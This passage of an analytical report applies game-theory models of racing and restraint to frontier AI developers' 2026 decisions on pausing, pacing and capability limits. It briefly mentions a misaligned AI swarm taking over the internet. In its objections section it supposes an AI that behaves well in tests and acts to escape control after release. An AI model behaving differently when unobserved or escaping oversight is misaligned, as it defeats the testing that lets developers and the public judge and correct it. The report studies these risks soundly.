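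Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a practical reason to take the second possibility seriously. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he writes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear as models got better at predicting text. He expects further transformative abilities soon, doesn't know what they will be, and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. Amodei is also concerned about future abilities. The Hugging Face incident did little economic damage, but he thinks that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

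### The speed of safety research

Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

The estimates in this disagreement fall on both sides of a cutoff in the pacing example. There, two equal firms above the safety threshold would wait for safety research to catch up only if it took less than about 15 months at a hazard of 9% a year, or 22 months at 12%. The firms might therefore wait voluntarily if the research took a year, but if it took many years they would keep racing unless a government stopped them. The comparison is loose because Amodei speaks of greatly reducing the risk, while the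 firms in the model wait until it is gone.

The cutoffs also depend on how much faster firms can race than safety research can advance. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that racing speed might have doubled. If it did and safety research did not speed up, the two hazard cutoffs in the pacing example would rise from 5% and 10% a year to 15% and 30%. If safety research also doubled in speed, they would rise to 10% and 20%. Acceleration therefore makes pacing harder to sustain even when safety research speeds up by the same factor, unless acceleration also raises the hazard.

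Neither speed is easy to measure. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Its estimate for GPT-5 the previous August was 3 hours. At the pace between those two estimates, the interval covers about eleven months of progress.

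As a measure of safety, Anthropic publishes automated misalignment scores, where lower is better. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, lists 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. It is encouraging that the more capable models score better, but they are also better at recognising a test. Setting the safety threshold also requires knowing what score would make a given level of capability safe, which nobody knows.

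### The prize and the cost of losing it

Anthropic has talked of a total addressable market of $30 trillion, meaning all the revenue sellers could conceivably compete for (Karpf, 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). The models' input is narrower. It is how much of a company's own profit depends on being ahead. In a $30 trillion market, a release could permanently raise a company's profits by 10% or double them, and the lone developer's stopping rule would justify a risk of up to 9% in the first case and up to 50% in the second.

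Companies have said a little about what they lose by falling behind. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that holding back Claude Mythos from February to June had probably used up much of a several-month lead. Anthropic also warned in its share prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

Neither statement includes an estimate of what a month's delay would cost. In the pacing example, a firm that paused for six weeks while its rival raced would lose about 2.3% of all its later profits. It would still gain by waiting if the delay raised its chance of avoiding disaster by more than that proportion.

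The evidence on enmity between states is mostly rhetoric. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth quotes President Trump as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", which suggests that losing would be very bad. But we can't tell from a slogan whether enmity is nearer 0.3 or 0.6, and that difference can determine whether a partial safety improvement makes the race in *Safety Not Guaranteed* more or less dangerous.

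### The discount rate

The discount rates in the game models are illustrative, but real release schedules help interpret them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days apart. If one round of the two-lab example lasts that long, a lab that values next year's payoff at 90% of this year's has a discount factor of 0.986 per round. The grim trigger can then support restraint at any hazard above about 0.07% a year. If the lab values next year's payoff at only 50% of this year's, the cutoff is about 3.3% a year.

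A 5% risk spread over a decade is roughly 0.5% a year, which lies between these cutoffs, so whether restraint is possible at that risk depends on how impatient the labs are. More frequent releases make restraint easier if rivals can respond to each one, because punishment then comes sooner.

### Several models fit the same conduct

Most of the events of 2026 fit all three views of the race, so it is hard to infer the models' uncertain inputs from what developers did that year.

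| Event | Rivalry makes recklessness rational | Shared danger supports restraint | Position and hostility decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: two company heads would support a pause if every rival joined | Each wants a binding deal but would break a voluntary one | Each would hold if it trusted the others | A pause would preserve the leaders' advantage |
| September: company heads call for pacing | Talk costs nothing while the race continues | They are trying to change what rivals expect | Leaders favour a slowdown and laggards object |
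| August to October: OpenAI pauses alone | It repaired a fault in order to resume racing | The danger made stopping worthwhile | It could afford a short delay |
| November: Anthropic delays a training run | A short delay brings good publicity at little cost | One company's caution invites others to follow | It had some lead to spare |

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh take the January answers to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did, as in a stag hunt. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could give the same answer, because it also prefers mutual restraint to mutual release. Its behavior would differ only after its rivals had stopped, when it would keep releasing.

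By June, Anthropic was arguing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, Quartz (2026) reported. Amodei's September essay went further and proposed three steps: evaluators embedded in each company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at global coordination. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also backed a slower pace.

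The two governments were much less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". China responded as a laggard would if it saw the proposal as a way to keep it behind. The American refusal is harder to explain, because a leader should find a freeze more attractive than a laggard does. It makes sense if Trump thinks the danger is small or expects the American lead to grow.

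#### A slowdown or a cartel?

The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Amodei also asked for antitrust waivers, while Altman said companies could begin without them. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, according to the Associated Press. The subscribers alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

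The models show why a court might find it hard to tell a joint slowdown for safety from collusion. In the pacing example, at a hazard of 9% a year, each firm is worth 16% more if both pace than if both race. The members of a cartel would also profit by slowing down together. The difference is whether the slowdown prevents a real danger, so a judge would need some estimate of the hazard too.

#### Stopping alone

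OpenAI's pauses look like the best evidence of restraint, since the company stopped without waiting for anyone else, but they could have at least two explanations. It paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks in August, and began a second pause on 20 September, after the internet-access failure. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm would slow down if the hazard were high enough, even if its rival kept racing. A company that thought its own faulty system was the only danger would also stop, but it would return to full speed after repairing the system.

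Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the second pause. A model ready for release has already finished most of its training, so the release is weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a rival's pause.

Anthropic's own delay is more informative because the company announced it while it was still under way. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed on 30 November that the company had postponed training. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic moved the start of its next large training run from November to January to improve its security and alignment work, and it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable.

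Rivals could now respond by delaying their own runs, but Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check either the original date or the new one. It also notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% that morning, although index funds had to buy the stock the same day. If investors expected the delay to cost Anthropic little, the delay is weak evidence that the company gave up much profit for safety.

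#### Agreeing on a limit

Pachocki's November proposal comes closest to putting a number on the safety threshold. It uses log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce major results in mathematics. Developers would agree not to go below a certain figure until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman and Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

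Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the search for a shared measure but saw serious problems with this one. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Figures from the article, reported by IT之家, show how misleading this omission can be. The capability score combines many tests.

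| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that such a limit would be easy to game and could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can produce misaligned systems. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a waiting period before companies use a new model to build its successor.

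Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity does not measure advances outside the first stage of training and that companies test on different data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi adds that models also divide text into units differently, which changes their scores.

Both companies say they want shared limits but disagree about how to measure them, so the exchange resembles a game in which two people want to meet but prefer different places. This problem doesn't arise in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because everyone can see where the safety threshold is. Two real companies could keep to an agreement and still race if the measure were poorly chosen.

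### Objections to the models

In a column, Kluth describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, then as a game of chicken, and hopes that the United States and China will turn it into a stag hunt. Critics could fairly complain that a theory with so many games, and several equilibria in some of them, can explain anything. Fudenberg and Koh's theorems exclude some outcomes, such as permanent pacing when the hazard is low, which answers the objection in principle. But predicting what real companies will do requires knowing the hazard well enough to tell which theorem applies.

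The models also treat each company or state as a single decision-maker. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement on pacing the frontier, and the American government rejected a slowdown that the heads of the country's leading AI companies supported. A single payoff can still describe a divided organisation if the same people usually win its arguments. If they don't, it becomes dangerous to rely on a grim trigger, the threat to end restraint permanently after one release. If a bolder faction independently gets its way in 10% of rounds at each of two labs, at least one lab releases in 19% of rounds, and restraint based on a grim trigger lasts about five rounds on average.

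Most of the models have two players, but the real field has more. The ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* still holds with more players, but threats can stop working. If the two-lab example is extended so that a lab releasing alone takes 0.5 from each rival, a grim trigger could restrain up to four labs at a hazard of 2%, and up to ten at a hazard of 10%. Alberto argues that two American companies dominate the frontier, which would make two-player models a fair first approximation, but a deal between those two would still have to hold when others entered.

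Kluth raises the deeper objection that AI systems might themselves become players. In the models, AI is only a source of danger. That simplification is reasonable if a system's chance of escaping control depends on its capability and the precautions around it, but not if the system chooses when to act. Such a system might behave well in every test, which would encourage developers to release it widely, and act only after the release. The hazard would then depend on what developers were watching for, so they could not estimate it separately from their own strategy.

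Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers can change the risk by how they train, test and hold back their systems. This is a good objection to models that assume a constant hazard, including the two-lab example. It is much weaker against *Racing to the precipice*, where teams choose their own safety levels, or Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where firms can avoid the hazard entirely by staying within the threshold. In both, the question is whether competition would let developers make the careful choices Amodei has in mind.

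In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they doubt that capability alone sets the pace of AI's effects, because they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly. If they are right, the models may exaggerate the reward for releasing first. If the extra 0.5 from releasing alone arrived five rounds late in the two-lab example, the lowest hazard at which a grim trigger works would fall from 0.58% to 0.33%, making restraint easier to sustain. Slow adoption would do less to reduce the hazard itself, because a system used only inside its developer's laboratory could still escape control.
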